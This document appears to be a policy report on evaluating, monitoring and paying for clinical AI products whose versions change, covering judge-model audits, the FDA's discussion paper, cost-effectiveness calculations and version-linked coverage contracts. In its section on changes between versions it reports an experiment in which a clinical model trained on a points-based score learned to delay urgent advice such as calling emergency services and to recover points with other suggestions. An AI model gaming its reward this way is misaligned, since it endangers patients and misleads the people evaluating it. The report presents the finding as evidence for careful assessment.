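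The judge's instructions can also change the results. In an audit of three commercial note-writing tools, changing only those instructions raised the share of suspected errors that the judge confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. An assessor who graded the old and new versions with different instructions could therefore see a large decline in performance that came entirely from the judge. Assessors should use the same judge model and instructions for both versions. If the judge's underlying model is updated, regrading answers that clinicians have already labelled would show whether its standards had changed.

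Clinicians should also review a random sample of answers that passed, since a judge can't refer errors it fails to detect. Adding more judges may not help. In the children's study, panels of different models agreed with physicians no better than the best single judge did, and the judges agreed with one another more than with physicians. Human graders also disagree with one another. Three urologists who reviewed an AI auditor's flags on 124 consultations reached only slight to fair agreement about which flags mattered. For questions on which clinicians reasonably differ, the assessor should report the range of their answers instead of a single correct one.

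Of 49 healthcare studies that used AI judges, 13 had no expert validation, and the others used a median of three experts.

### What changes between versions

Experiments from 2026 show that a change meant to improve a clinical language model can make it worse in another respect. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* describes one in which a new instruction reduced the rate of unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points when scored by the main judge model, and by 13.1 points when scored by a judge from a different model family. The instruction also reduced the share of correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the underlying model.

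The range from 2 to 58 points is a reason to be cautious about the MHRA participants' view that new instructions are low risk. It also means a vendor can't assume that instructions tested with one model will work as well with the next. An assessor who scored only overconfidence would have approved the change and missed the drop in correct diagnoses.

In another experiment, researchers trained a model for clinical consultations using a score that added up points from a list of criteria. The model learned to delay decisive advice, such as calling emergency services, and recover the points by adding other suggestions. On physicians' criteria that were not used in training, its answers were less appropriate than the untrained model's. In a third experiment, judges with detailed criteria preferred the trained version of a medical model, while judges without them rated its answers lower for factual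 correctness.

The experiments did not measure harm to patients, and they compared versions that researchers had built, not successive releases of a product on sale. But a vendor that tries many sets of instructions and keeps the one its judge scores highest makes the same kind of selection. A payer should therefore ask for results from a judge and a set of cases that the vendor did not use to choose the new version.

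### The FDA's discussion paper

In its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA asks for views on how to test and monitor these products. The paper sets no requirements and leaves open whether the FDA already has the legal powers it would need. Covington warns in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that formal policy could be months or years away.

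Whether the FDA has cleared a generative AI device depends on what counts as one. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), written by a consultancy that prepares FDA applications, counts UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. UpDoc uses a language model for the conversation, with a fixed protocol behind it.

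The FDA suggests judging risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Recommending hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy would rate low, and advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department would rate high. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the rating.

Tests before release would have two parts, both applied to the finished product as configured for use. The first is benchmarking, or running the product on standard sets of cases. Innolitics lists ten elements, which overlap with the behavioural suite above and include recognising emergencies, staying within scope, expressing uncertainty, giving consistent answers over repeated runs, and performing equally well for different groups of patients. Refusing too often or sending everyone to hospital counts as a failure.

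The second part, clinical confirmation, could range from a test on past patient data to a prospective study, depending on the risk. The options in between are silent use in a live workflow, conversations with actors playing patients, and clinicians' review of real cases. For text with no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the product with a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician in practice. According to the law firm WSGR, the FDA also asks whether the product should sometimes be compared with the care patients would get without it. That comparison would help payers most, because coverage decisions depend on it.

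After release, the manufacturer could repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and whenever the underlying model changes. It could also have independent clinicians review samples of real answers, and watch for drift. The FDA mentions contracts and technical controls as ways to detect an update by the model's developer. Under the proposed master file scheme, developers could commit to announcing updates, though the FDA acknowledges they have little incentive to disclose information.

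The FDA's most consequential question is whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. If it did, payers would make their first coverage decision with less evidence and would be paying for the tool before the rest arrived. To benefit from the closer monitoring, they would need to see the results, but according to Arnold & Porter's summary, the FDA names clinicians, hospitals, professional societies and standards bodies as possible monitoring partners, not payers.

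### Responses in October and November

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. In *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, Reuter (2026) reported in November that the comments came from patients, providers and device companies.

In 2024, Innolitics proposed to the FDA that manufacturers trade study before release for monitoring afterward. It argues that a study before release tests one version in one group of patients, whereas monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. The trade would save the firm's clients money, and monitoring finds a failure only after patients have encountered it. Lenz doubts that the FDA would follow through, because it has been reluctant to use similar flexibility it offered for other devices. Lenz also notes that the FDA does not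 explain how a manufacturer should set the pass mark for a product whose output varies, which would leave even a strict monitoring plan without a clear standard.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) objects to testing a product's general "competency". The Chamber, whose members include device makers, model developers and employers that provide health cover, wants tests of specific tasks, developed with industry, that show where a product is reliable and where it isn't. It also wants clear criteria for placing a product on the risk scale, and it opposes treating tools for patients as riskier by default. Task-specific results would also suit payers, because payers cover a product for particular uses. But if industry helped choose the tasks, payers would need to help too, or the tests might leave out outcomes such as unnecessary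 referrals.

Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups want the FDA to hold developers responsible for safety and performance because developers are best placed to evaluate their products. That is reasonable for the model and the instructions, but developers can't easily see whether hospital staff have stopped checking the summaries, so hospitals would still have to supply that information.

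Similar disagreements predate the paper. The device industry group AdvaMed told the FDA in an earlier consultation that there is "no one-size-fits all approach" to monitoring and opposed universal requirements, Healthcare Dive reported. According to RAPS, AdvaMed also argued that the FDA's existing powers were sufficient for generative AI, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its review routes.

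### When the tool is not a device

The FDA's proposals would not cover tools outside the legal definition of a device, which may include many that draft notes or contact patients. Covington notes that the discussion paper leaves open which generative tools fall outside that definition. An assessor of an unregulated tool has no authorisation to start from and no public record of incidents, so it has to create its own baseline.

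An assessor can start by asking the vendor to describe every layer of the product, including the release of the underlying model, and to agree on how it will report changes. NICE's standard 16 already gives English buyers a basis for requesting that agreement. The assessor can then run the behavioural suite before purchase and try the tool silently on local records. If each output is stored with the model release and the version of the instructions that produced it, a reviewer can later tell which configuration produced each error.

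A hospital can also check for unannounced changes. Innolitics has proposed rerunning tests every night to detect when a cloud provider alters its model. Suppose a hospital runs 50 fixed cases each night, and normally two of them fail. If it investigates whenever seven or more fail, it can expect a false alarm about once every nine months, assuming the cases fail independently. If an update tripled the failure rate to 12%, the chance of an alarm within five nights would be about 92%. A smaller change would take longer to detect, and the tests would not detect new faults that the 50 cases don't cover.

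Each quarter, clinicians could compare a random sample of 150 AI-written summaries with the original patient records, including those that users accepted without edits. A sample of that size would probably reveal a rise in serious omissions from 4% to 12% of summaries, but not a rise to 6%. Hospitals with the same product could pool their samples to detect smaller changes, and sharing the results would partly make up for the lack of a public database.

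## Cost-effectiveness when the product changes

Monitoring and the errors it finds both cost money. A new version can be as accurate as the old one but worse value if it sends more people for tests or takes more staff time to check.

Health economists measure health gains in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health. By putting a price on a QALY, they can weigh health against cost in a single figure:

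Net monetary benefit = QALYs gained × value of a QALY − extra cost

If the result is positive, the product is worth buying at that price.

### Where price and accuracy enter

*Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* (Hill and Roadevin, 2026) applied this calculation to NHS breast screening. It compared three ways of using AI with current practice, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. The study simulated women from their first invitation at age 50 until death, using accuracy data for the AI from the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial and valuing a QALY at £20,000. Hill also led the Sheffield report on frontier AI.

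| Who reads the mammogram | QALYs gained per woman | Change in lifetime cost per woman | Net monetary benefit per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist and AI | 0.00019 | −£31.07 | £35 |
| AI alone | 0.00009 | −£159.55 | £161 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 0.00023 | +£72.79 | −£68 |

When AI replaces one radiologist, the health gain is worth £3.80 per woman (0.00019 QALYs × £20,000 per QALY). The other £31 comes from lower costs, mainly because radiologists do fewer readings, which cost about £25 each. The NHS would save that money only if it spent less on readers. Some services could spend less on outside readers, but the UK has 29% fewer consultant radiologists than it needs, so many hospitals would probably use the freed time for other work.

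The software costs £2.02 per screen to license and another £3.89 for IT, governance and the staff time needed to introduce and oversee it. A woman can attend up to seven screens, which count as about five after discounting future costs at 3.5% a year. An extra cost of about £7 per screen would therefore cancel the £35 benefit of replacing one radiologist. It would take a larger extra cost to cancel the benefit of replacing both, and that option still had the highest net monetary benefit when Hill and Roadevin doubled the cost of the AI.

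An update could add such costs without changing the licence fee. Suppose a new version raised the share of women recalled by one percentage point, and one in three of the extra women had a biopsy as well as an ultrasound. At the study's prices, each extra recall would cost about £200, or £2 per screen, which is as much as the licence. The simulation doesn't cover this because it uses one version of one product for two decades of screening.

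For a tool that flags people for further tests, the net benefit per person screened is roughly

p × Se × V − (1 − p) × (1 − Sp) × F − c

p is the share of people who have the condition, and Se and Sp are the tool's sensitivity and specificity. V is the value of finding a case, minus the cost of diagnosis and treatment. F is the cost of a false alarm, and c is the software's cost per person, including upkeep.

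Suppose 10% of people screened have the condition, finding a case is worth £500 and a false alarm costs £100. One percentage point of sensitivity is then worth 50p per person screened, and one point of specificity is worth 90p. An update that gained two points of sensitivity and lost two of specificity would cost the payer 80p per person, even if the vendor charged nothing for it. If only 2% of people screened had the condition, a point of sensitivity would be worth 10p and a point of specificity 98p.

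The most accurate setting is not always the best value. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Economic evaluation for medical artificial intelligence*, modelled 30 years of screening for diabetic eye disease among 251,535 people in China, using one AI model at 1,100 thresholds. The most accurate setting had a sensitivity of 93.3% and a specificity of 87.7%. The most cost-effective setting had a sensitivity of 96.3% and a specificity of 80.4%. It cost $14.8 million more than the most accurate setting and gained 839 more QALYs, at about $17,700 per additional QALY.

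That result depends on valuing a QALY at $30,828, three times China's economic output per head. At a third of that value, the extra QALYs would be worth $8.6 million, less than they cost. A vendor that tunes each update for the highest accuracy could move the product away from the setting a payer would choose.

### What an uncalibrated update costs

In a tuberculosis study, Codlin and colleagues ran two versions of Lunit's software on the same X-rays. With the threshold left at 0.217, the update raised the average from about six laboratory tests per case found to about eight. But it added 570 tests and only 17 cases, so each extra case took about 34 tests.

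Whether that is worth paying for depends on the price of a test. If finding a case is worth V and a test costs t, the programme breaks even when

17 × V = 570 × t, so t = V ÷ 33.5

Suppose finding a case gains 0.8 QALYs, the payer values a QALY at $1,000, and treatment costs $200. V is then $600, and the extra tests are worth doing only if each costs less than about $18. The table uses these invented values to compare the new version with the old one at its original threshold, for the 2,708 people in the study.

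| Cost of one test | New version, threshold still 0.217 | New version, threshold reset to 0.480 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $4,500 better | $650 worse |
| $20 | $1,200 worse | $1,300 worse |
| $40 | $12,600 worse | $2,600 worse |

With the threshold reset, the new version finds the same 253 cases as the old one with 65 more tests, a difference that could be due to chance.

A payer should compare versions of a product at the best threshold for each. At $10 a test, the update seems worthwhile if the threshold stays the same, but lowering the old version's threshold would have achieved nearly the same gain. The two versions perform much the same at sensitivities above 75%, so the old one would have found about as many extra cases with about as many extra tests. If those tests are worth doing at $10, the old threshold was already too high. When each version is used at its best threshold, the new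 one is worth about the same as the old one for general screening, which gives the vendor no grounds for a higher fee. Its better ranking of people with previous tuberculosis might justify a higher fee in a programme that screens many of them.

In routine screening, finding each extra case would probably take more than 34 tests. The original programme X-rayed 30,135 people and sent 3,231 for a laboratory test. The study includes almost none of the other 27,000. If the update pushed 1% of those people over the threshold, the programme would do another 270 tests and find few or no cases among them. Each extra case would then take about 50 tests.

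### What a one-off model leaves out

An economic model usually assumes that a product's price, accuracy and use will stay as they were on the day of the analysis. Hill and colleagues list the costs this leaves out when a product keeps changing.

The first is assurance, which includes monitoring performance, auditing outputs, responding to incidents, managing cybersecurity, validating updates and retraining staff. This work tends to grow as more sites use the product, and frequent updates can make it expensive. Suppose a site spends £20,000 to reset and check the threshold for each new version, and the vendor releases two versions a year. A site that screens 20,000 people a year would pay £2 per person, and one that screens 5,000 would pay £8. A site should install a new version only if the gain per person, multiplied by the number of people it will screen before the next release, exceeds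 the cost of recalibrating. Small sites may do better to skip releases, if the vendor lets them.

Use can also change after adoption. Vendors often charge per user or per use, so the bill grows as staff find new tasks for a tool. If a hospital budgets for 50,000 AI summaries a year at £2 each, but staff request 150,000 once the tool is built into every visit, the bill triples to £300,000. The extra summaries might be of simple records that staff could already read quickly.

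More sensitive software can lead to more tests, referrals and years of follow-up elsewhere in the health system. These costs come before most of the benefits and often fall on a different budget. In the breast screening simulation, for example, every woman diagnosed with cancer has a yearly mammogram for ten years afterwards.

Savings in staff time should be counted cautiously. Hill and colleagues want companies to measure the time saved after subtracting the time people spend checking the AI's output, show how this shortens waits or prevents harm, and then estimate the effect on patients' health. The economic model should carry the uncertainty through each step. Hill and colleagues doubt that a developer can do this alone, because hospitals will use the freed time differently.

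They recommend that NICE ask for costs over the product's whole life, and that companies show how the result changes with the frequency of updates, the intensity of monitoring, and growth in use. They consider this feasible now, because NICE already counts recurring costs when it assesses screening programmes and managed diagnostic services. Procurement and cybersecurity costs would be harder to include, because they vary so much between hospitals. Where uncertainty remains, NICE could recommend a product on condition that someone tracks its effect on budgets, limits its use, or ties its price to the evidence.

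Hill and colleagues explicitly do not ask companies to forecast price changes. That is sensible, since a forecast would be guesswork, but a vendor can still offer a low price until a hospital depends on its product and then raise it. Payers therefore need to address later prices in the contract.

### How much monitoring is worth paying for

Since monitoring is itself a recurring cost, a payer needs to know how much of it to buy. Value of information analysis estimates how much better a decision would be, on average, if the decision-maker learned more first. The upper limit is the value of perfect information:

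Average net benefit if the payer learns the truth and then chooses − net benefit of the best choice it can make now

Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Value of Sample Information Calculations for Risk Prediction Model Validation*, used this method to decide how large a validation study should be. They used data from patients outside the United States to build a model that predicts death soon after a heart attack, then considered using it in the United States. They set the treatment threshold at a 2% risk, which implies that catching one true case is worth 49 false alarms. The expected benefit of a validation study of 1,000 patients was equivalent to identifying 806 more true cases a year across the United States, or to about 39,500 fewer false alarms. Studying more than 4,000 patients added little.

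The same reasoning applies to monitoring. Suppose a breast screening programme finds 120 cancers a year and has agreed to cover its software for three years. There is a 10% chance that the software's sensitivity has already fallen from 90% to 85%, in which case it will miss 18 more cancers over the three years. At £15,000 per missed cancer, the payer's loss would be £270,000. Returning to an earlier version and revalidating it would cost £40,000.

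With no further information, the payer should leave the software as it is, because a £40,000 correction would prevent an expected loss of only £27,000 (10% × £270,000). If the payer could learn immediately whether the software needed correcting, it would pay for the correction only when needed and gain an average of 10% × (£270,000 − £40,000) = £23,000. Monitoring therefore cannot be worth more than £23,000 over the three years.

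Real monitoring is worth less because it takes time and raises false alarms. The table uses the waiting times for the cumulative sum charts described earlier and an assumed cost of £5,000 to investigate a false alarm.

| Monitoring | Average wait for an alarm after a real fall | Worth to each programme over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect and immediate | None | £23,000 |
| Own chart, alarm limit 2.5 | 14 months | About £11,000 |
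| Own chart, alarm limit 4 | 26 months | About £3,000 |
| Chart shared by ten programmes, alarm limit 2.5 | 6 weeks | About £20,000 |

The lower alarm limit raises more false alarms, but it is worth more than three times as much as the higher one, which takes 26 months to raise an alarm and so leaves little time to benefit from a correction. Even so, if a chart cost £5,000 a year to run, a single programme would spend £15,000 to gain £11,000. Ten programmes sharing a chart would gain about £200,000, so they could afford a much better one. This gain depends on the change affecting all ten, as a new release from the vendor would. To detect local changes, each programme would still need its own log of flags, which costs far less than tracking diagnoses.

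The 10% chance that the product has lost accuracy is a guess, and nobody has good figures for how often this happens. Without monitoring, the payer should correct the software straight away if the chance is above about 15%. A programme that runs its own chart at the lower alarm limit would do better to wait for an alarm unless the chance is above about 25%, ignoring the cost of running the chart. Monitoring is worth nothing if the payer can't act on the result, for instance because the vendor has withdrawn the earlier version and the payer can't leave the contract.

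### What published evaluations report

Few published evaluations account for product changes. In *Addressing the need for economic modelling*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) reviewed HTA reports published since 2012 on diagnostic tests and noted that most evaluations assume a test's accuracy stays constant throughout the modelled period.

*Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Support in Computed Tomography-Based Lung Cancer Screening* models 20 years using accuracy figures from a single study. In that study, the AI outperformed radiologists when they had no earlier scans, but only matched them when they did. The evaluation's conclusion is about AI on the initial scan, so this difference matters mainly if a payer applies the result to later rounds of screening.

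In *Systematic review of cost effectiveness and budget impact of artificial intelligence*, El Arab and Al Moosa (2025) classify 12 of 19 evaluations as "dynamic or semi-dynamic", meaning they allow for change over time, but also write that most of the models used fixed probabilities. They argue that static models overstate the benefits of AI because they ignore its ability to learn, but if learning made a product better, a static model would understate its benefits. Overstatement is more likely to come from falling accuracy or missing costs, and they found that many evaluations left out the costs of integration and maintenance.

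Other reviews found similar omissions. *Beyond diagnostic accuracy* reports that models of AI in endoscopy often assume constant performance and rarely include training, software maintenance or cybersecurity. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* adds that reported financial returns may combine savings in staff time with hospital income from extra procedures, which is a cost to whoever pays the bill.

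These omissions matter because the estimated benefits are often small. *The value for money of artificial intelligence-empowered precision medicine* covers 48 evaluations and reports that AI saved money or was cost-effective in 89% of the main analyses, though it warns that these results may be systematically optimistic. In the evaluations that measured QALYs, the middle half of the net monetary benefit estimates ranged from $18 to $986. For products near the bottom of that range, a modest monitoring cost could eliminate the benefit.

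CHEERS-AI, a checklist for reporting economic evaluations of AI, should make such gaps easier to see. Elvidge, Hawksworth and colleagues (2024), in *Consolidated Health Economic Evaluation Reporting Standards for Interventions That Use Artificial Intelligence*, developed it through three rounds of expert surveys. It keeps the 28 items of the general CHEERS checklist, expands eight of them and adds ten new ones. Several deal with change:

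- which version the study evaluated, and whether it is locked or adaptive;
- what the purchase price includes, and what it costs to introduce and maintain the product;
- how any learning over time affects performance, and how the study measured or modelled it;
- how far features of the AI make the cost-effectiveness estimate more uncertain.

When Elvidge and colleagues tried the checklist on nine published evaluations, none reported on learning over time. They also say that nobody had yet observed a health AI product becoming more effective by learning in use. They think it is more urgent for studies to report how often the algorithm is updated and whether the price covers those updates.

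The CHEERS-AI checklist's items on change over time apply only to products that learn. A locked product that loses accuracy when a hospital changes its scanners would be covered, at best, by the general item on uncertainty. The checklist also sets standards for what a study reports, not how it models the product. Hill and Roadevin followed the checklist, named the software version and included the cost of oversight, but still held accuracy constant.

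Uptake of CHEERS-AI is hard to judge so far. *Health Economic Considerations for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* found that seven of 18 evaluations used the general checklist and none mentioned CHEERS-AI, but most were published before it existed. Hill and colleagues suggest that NICE could require CHEERS-AI.

Xie and colleagues would address this gap earlier, in the accuracy studies from which economists take their figures. They propose that any study of an AI test, whether or not the product learns, should report the test's performance over time or discuss the limits of not knowing it. They acknowledge that such data are hard to obtain. A payer that already logs versions, flags and confirmed diagnoses for monitoring would have much of the data an economist needs to update the cost-effectiveness model.

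## Tying coverage and payment to a version

A payer that detects a change can respond only if its coverage decision or contract gives it the right to. A decision that names only a product stays in force however the vendor later changes the software. A payer can instead name the version it assessed and agree with the vendor at the outset how it will learn of changes, which changes reopen the decision, what it will pay during a review and when it will stop paying.

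Suppose a regional health service pays £3 a scan for software that marks possible lung nodules on 200,000 CT scans a year. The service has assessed release 4.2 for use in adults at a threshold of 0.30, with a radiologist reading every scan.

### Naming what is covered

If the vendor later let the software sign off normal scans by itself, the product's name and model might stay the same, but the service would be paying for something it had never assessed. Hill and colleagues give a similar example, a triage system that at first flags high-risk patients for a clinician and later books appointments or routes patients without a clinician. They suggest that each NICE recommendation state which tasks fall outside it.

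They also want companies to describe a product the same way in HTA submissions, trial registries, marketing and deployment documents, or to explain the differences. A buyer can compare these descriptions without technical help. If a company markets a "clinical assistant" but the assessed configuration only summarises consultations, staff will probably use the tool for tasks that nobody assessed.

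The service also has to decide which releases its decision covers. If it covered only release 4.2, a security patch would end coverage, but covering "4.2 and later" would include every update, however much it changed the system. The service could instead cover 4.2 and any later release that passes an agreed test comparing it with 4.2. The vendor chooses the release numbers, so the rule shouldn't depend on whether an update is called 4.3 or 5.0.

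To pay by version, a payer also needs bills or records that show which version was used. US billing codes identify the service provided, not the software version. Code 92229, for example, covers automated reading of retinal photographs at the point of care with any product, so an insurer cannot tell from the code which vendor's software was used, let alone which version.

Medicare has a precedent in laboratory testing. Under a programme called MolDX, which several of its regional contractors use, laboratories register each molecular test and put the test's own identifier on the claim beside the general billing code. Insurers could ask for AI software to be identified in the same way, with a new identifier for each release. The unique device identifier, which should change with each version, might work for this. But it would not show when a hospital changes the software's threshold, and tools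 that are not medical devices would need another system. A vendor that updates its product every month would also need to register releases automatically.

Hip implants show why the detail is worth recording. Ntais and Talias cite an analysis of 402,051 hip replacements in the registry for England and Wales, which found that metal-on-metal implants needed repeat surgery more often than other types and that the risk rose with the size of the implant's head. Researchers could not have found either pattern in the registry if it had recorded only that a patient had a new hip.

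### Hearing about changes

Germany's statutory insurers reimburse prescription health apps once the Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices has listed them. Under *§ 139e SGB 5* (Gesetze im Internet), makers must tell the institute without delay when they have made significant changes to an app, whether or not it uses AI.

The current definition of a significant change comes from the Bundesministerium für Gesundheit's *Zweite Verordnung zur Änderung der Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen-Verordnung* (2026), a health ministry regulation published in January. It includes changes that substantially affect an app's safety, function or quality, its data protection and security, or the proof that it benefits patients. A change in the group of patients for whom the maker has shown a benefit also counts. The proof criterion is broader than a regulator's usual test because it covers updates that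 leave an app safe but make the original trial a poor guide to its value.

The duty to report substantial changes still leaves gaps for payers. It applies to changes the maker has already made, so it doesn't guarantee advance warning, and the notice goes to the institute rather than the insurers. The maker is also the first to judge whether a change is substantial, so one that retrains a model and considers the effect minor does not have to report it. Makers can report bundles of small corrections up to four times a year, but these concern the wording of the app's public listing.

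A vendor also can't report changes it doesn't know about, and Hill and colleagues point out that manufacturers may not learn when a hospital changes how it uses a product. Hill and colleagues suggest contracts that state who monitors changes, who keeps the version records and who starts a review. In the nodule example, the vendor would report new releases, and each hospital would report new scanners, new thresholds and any change in who reads the scans.

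### Deciding what reopens the decision

Hill and colleagues think it is unrealistic to list every change that might matter. They propose a short list of changes that always prompt a review, and a rule allowing results from routine use to prompt one too. The table combines their triggers with those of Ntais and Talias.

| | Trigger | Proposed by |
|---|---|---|
| Announced changes | New intended use or indication | Both |
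| | Retraining, or a change in data sources | Both |
| | New patient group or care setting | Hill and colleagues |
| | More autonomy, or a different role in care | Hill and colleagues |
| | Changed safety controls, or major new links to other systems | Hill and colleagues |
| | A change outside the agreed plan | Ntais and Talias |
| | A new price, a new alternative or contract renewal | Ntais and Talias |
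| Observed results | A safety signal | Both |
| | Falling performance, overall or in a subgroup | Both |
| | A marked change in use or cost | Both |
| | A shift in the incoming data | Ntais and Talias |
| | Failure to carry out the agreed monitoring | Both |

Neither paper gives numbers, so a payer has to decide from the product's value how large a fall in performance should count. Suppose the nodule software is worth £4 a scan to the service, which pays £3, and each percentage point of sensitivity is worth 50p a scan. If sensitivity fell by more than two points, the software would be worth less than the service pays for it. Detecting a fall from 90% to 88% in routine use takes about 1,470 confirmed cases, which could take years to collect. The service should therefore look for small losses by testing each release on stored scans before installing it. In routine use, it can set triggers for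 changes that show quickly, such as a doubling of the flag rate on one scanner.

Small updates need their own trigger because together they may alter accuracy, clinicians' workload or clinicians' reliance on the tool. Hill and colleagues want the company's change plan to set that trigger but do not suggest a number.

One way to set a limit is to count changed answers. The service keeps release 4.2's answers on 1,000 stored scans, runs every later release on the same scans, and reopens the decision once 50 answers differ from those of 4.2. If each monthly update changed ten answers and none of the changes cancelled out, the service would reach the limit after five months, even though no single update looked important. Fibresolve's second version changed ten answers in 300, or about 33 per 1,000, so this rule would allow one update of that size but probably not two.

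The count includes changes for better or worse, so an improved product could reach the limit of 50 as easily as a worse one. Reaching it should lead first to a review of which patients gained and lost, and to a full reassessment only if those differences matter. For a tool that writes text, the service would instead count failures in a suite of test cases, because the wording varies even without an update.

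A review date alone is a weak trigger for reassessment, since NICE seldom carried out the reviews it used to schedule. NICE is now moving towards managing guidance over a technology's whole life, but Hill and colleagues think it will still be hard to tell when new information justifies a reassessment.

Ntais and Talias would give every decision a named owner with the authority to act on the findings. A payer can also decide in advance what happens if nobody does the review. If the old terms continue, neither the vendor nor the payer has a reason to hurry. If coverage lapses, patients may lose a useful tool because the reviewing office was short of staff. A price that falls until the review takes place keeps the tool in use, but it would be unfair to a vendor that had supplied its evidence on time, so the price should fall only when the vendor is late. When the payer is late, it could pay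 for an outside reviewer.

### Making it worthwhile to report

Strict triggers can tempt a vendor to update its system without disclosing it, while loose ones miss changes in value. Hill and colleagues do not resolve this tradeoff. A simple calculation shows what determines whether the vendor discloses an update.

Reporting a change costs the vendor R. If it keeps quiet, the payer discovers the change with probability q and charges a penalty P. Ignoring reputation and legal duties, reporting is the cheaper choice when

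q × P > R

The nodule software earns its vendor £600,000 a year. Suppose each notice of a change starts a six-month review during which the service pays 20% less, which costs the vendor £60,000. If the service would discover one unreported change in ten, the vendor is better off reporting only if the penalty exceeds £600,000, a full year's income, and few vendors would sign a contract with a penalty that large.

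The service can instead lower the cost of reporting an update and raise the chance of catching an unreported one. If it returned the withheld money whenever a release proved no worse, reporting a sound update would cost the vendor perhaps £5,000, mostly for paperwork and delay. If the service also ran fixed test cases every night and caught half of all unreported changes, a penalty of just over £10,000 would be enough to make reporting cheaper than hiding a change.

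It also helps to set a lower threshold for reporting a change than for reviewing one. The vendor could log every change, however small, while only changes on the trigger list would lead to a review. The service would learn about bug fixes without having to reassess them, and could check the log if results later got worse.

### Paying while the answer is open

When a vendor announces a release, the service can keep using and paying for the old version until the new one passes evaluation. That isn't possible if the vendor updates a cloud product for all customers at once. The service then has to decide what to pay for software whose value it doesn't yet know.

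German insurers' experience with health apps shows the risk of paying first and correcting the price later. An app of low or moderate risk can be listed for reimbursement on a trial basis while its maker gathers proof of benefit. The maker sets the price for the first year, after which a negotiated price applies. The trial listing often lasts longer than a year, so insurers keep paying the maker's price and later reclaim the difference between it and the negotiated price.

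GKV-Spitzenverband (2026), the national association of statutory insurers, reports that makers' prices averaged €544 up to the end of 2025, compared with €227 for negotiated prices. By then, of the 60 apps listed on trial, 34 had won a permanent place, ten were still on trial, and 16 had lost their place because they could not show a benefit. Insurers had paid €63 million in advance while waiting for negotiated prices. They had paid another €56 million in the first year because of the makers' higher prices, with no right to reclaim it. Some makers have become insolvent and cannot repay what they owe.

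The association wants to abolish trial listing, so it has an interest in stressing the costs. But more than half of the trial apps eventually proved a benefit, and trial listing gave some patients earlier access to them. Insurers' main problem was the price during the trial. A payer reviewing a new software release could withhold part of the fee instead of trying to recover it later. If the nodule service withheld 20% of the fee for six months, it would hold £60,000 whatever happened to the vendor.

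France has several schemes that also pay before the evidence is complete. *Early and accelerated access programs for medical devices in the European Union* (Haon, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) describes them as of June 2025. *Forfait innovation* pays temporarily while a company collects clinical evidence. Transitional coverage applies between certification and a reimbursement decision. PECAN pays for sufficiently mature digital devices for one year. A digital product could go through several releases in that year, so the final evidence might describe a version patients no longer use.

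Haon and colleagues argue that such schemes tend to produce too little useful evidence unless they have explicit rules on data collection and renewal. They also think limits on eligibility and volume can share the financial risk better than improvised exceptions. Their study compares the schemes' rules rather than their results. A payer could apply the same kind of limit to a new software release, for example by paying for it at only three hospitals until the first results arrive.

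Germany has also tried linking price to results. According to a joint letter from GKV-Spitzenverband and the makers' associations, the law required them to make at least 20% of each app's price depend on performance from 2026. That would be about €45 of the average negotiated price of €227. Makers do not have to report the first data on how long and how often people use their apps until 15 April 2027, and the first reports on patients' own view of their health are due a year later.

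The data will be a poor guide to a new version even after they arrive. Makers collect the figures by calendar quarter, so after a mid-February release, that quarter's figures would cover two versions. They would be due by 15 October, eight months after the release. Use is also a poor measure of benefit, since an update that sent more reminders could raise weekly use without making anyone healthier. From 2028, makers must also give patients disease-specific questionnaires at the start and end of use, but patients can decline to answer, and those who do well may be more willing to reply.

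The insurers and the makers both called the scheme disproportionate, arguing that it would produce no new insight and that they could already agree on performance-based prices voluntarily. They also noted that the pricing duty began more than a year before the data. For software that changes often, a payer would do better to base the withheld fee on the paired test of the new release, which takes days and shows the effect of the update alone.

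Medicare covers some treatments only if providers collect data on them, an arrangement it calls coverage with evidence development. Its policy on heart valves inserted through a catheter requires a multidisciplinary team, sets conditions on hospitals and their procedure volumes, and makes hospitals take part in an audited registry. The registry tracks deaths, strokes, repeat procedures, quality of life and how long the valves last. Ntais and Talias describe the policy as a working example but caution that it does not prove such arrangements generally succeed. A registry for AI software would also need to record the release and threshold used for each result.

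NICE's early-use recommendations make access depend on collecting evidence. Hill and colleagues suggest using this approach for products that change often, with more active monitoring than usual and clear responsibility for triggering a review. Japan lets manufacturers apply for a higher price after listing if data from routine use show a benefit they could not prove at first. Because the manufacturer decides whether to apply, this arrangement can reward a product that improves but won't detect one that gets worse.

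The price may also need to change as use grows. A 2026 German draft law would have cut a health app's price from 2027 by at least 2% if insurers' patients received it more than 3,000 times a year, and by at least 30% if they received it more than 100,000 times. SVDGV, an association of health app makers, asked the government to drop the proposal, arguing that it went beyond the recommendations of the government's finance commission. A volume discount can limit the added cost when staff find new uses for a tool, but it doesn't show whether those uses are worthwhile.

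### Stopping and going back

Before anyone depends on a product, the payer should decide when it will stop covering it. Ntais and Talias note that devices often stay in use because hospitals have already spent the money, clinicians are used to them, a contract requires it, or nobody is responsible for deciding whether to stop. They want exit criteria, a responsible person and a transition plan in place at adoption.

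Hill and colleagues want NICE to state what happens if a regulator withdraws its approval or issues a formal safety warning, if the company fails to do the agreed monitoring, or if hospitals don't meet the conditions of use. Some of these triggers are easy to enforce because they need no judgement about accuracy. Others depend on results, as in the triage example, where rising safety incidents or systematic bias would lead to review, restriction or withdrawal.

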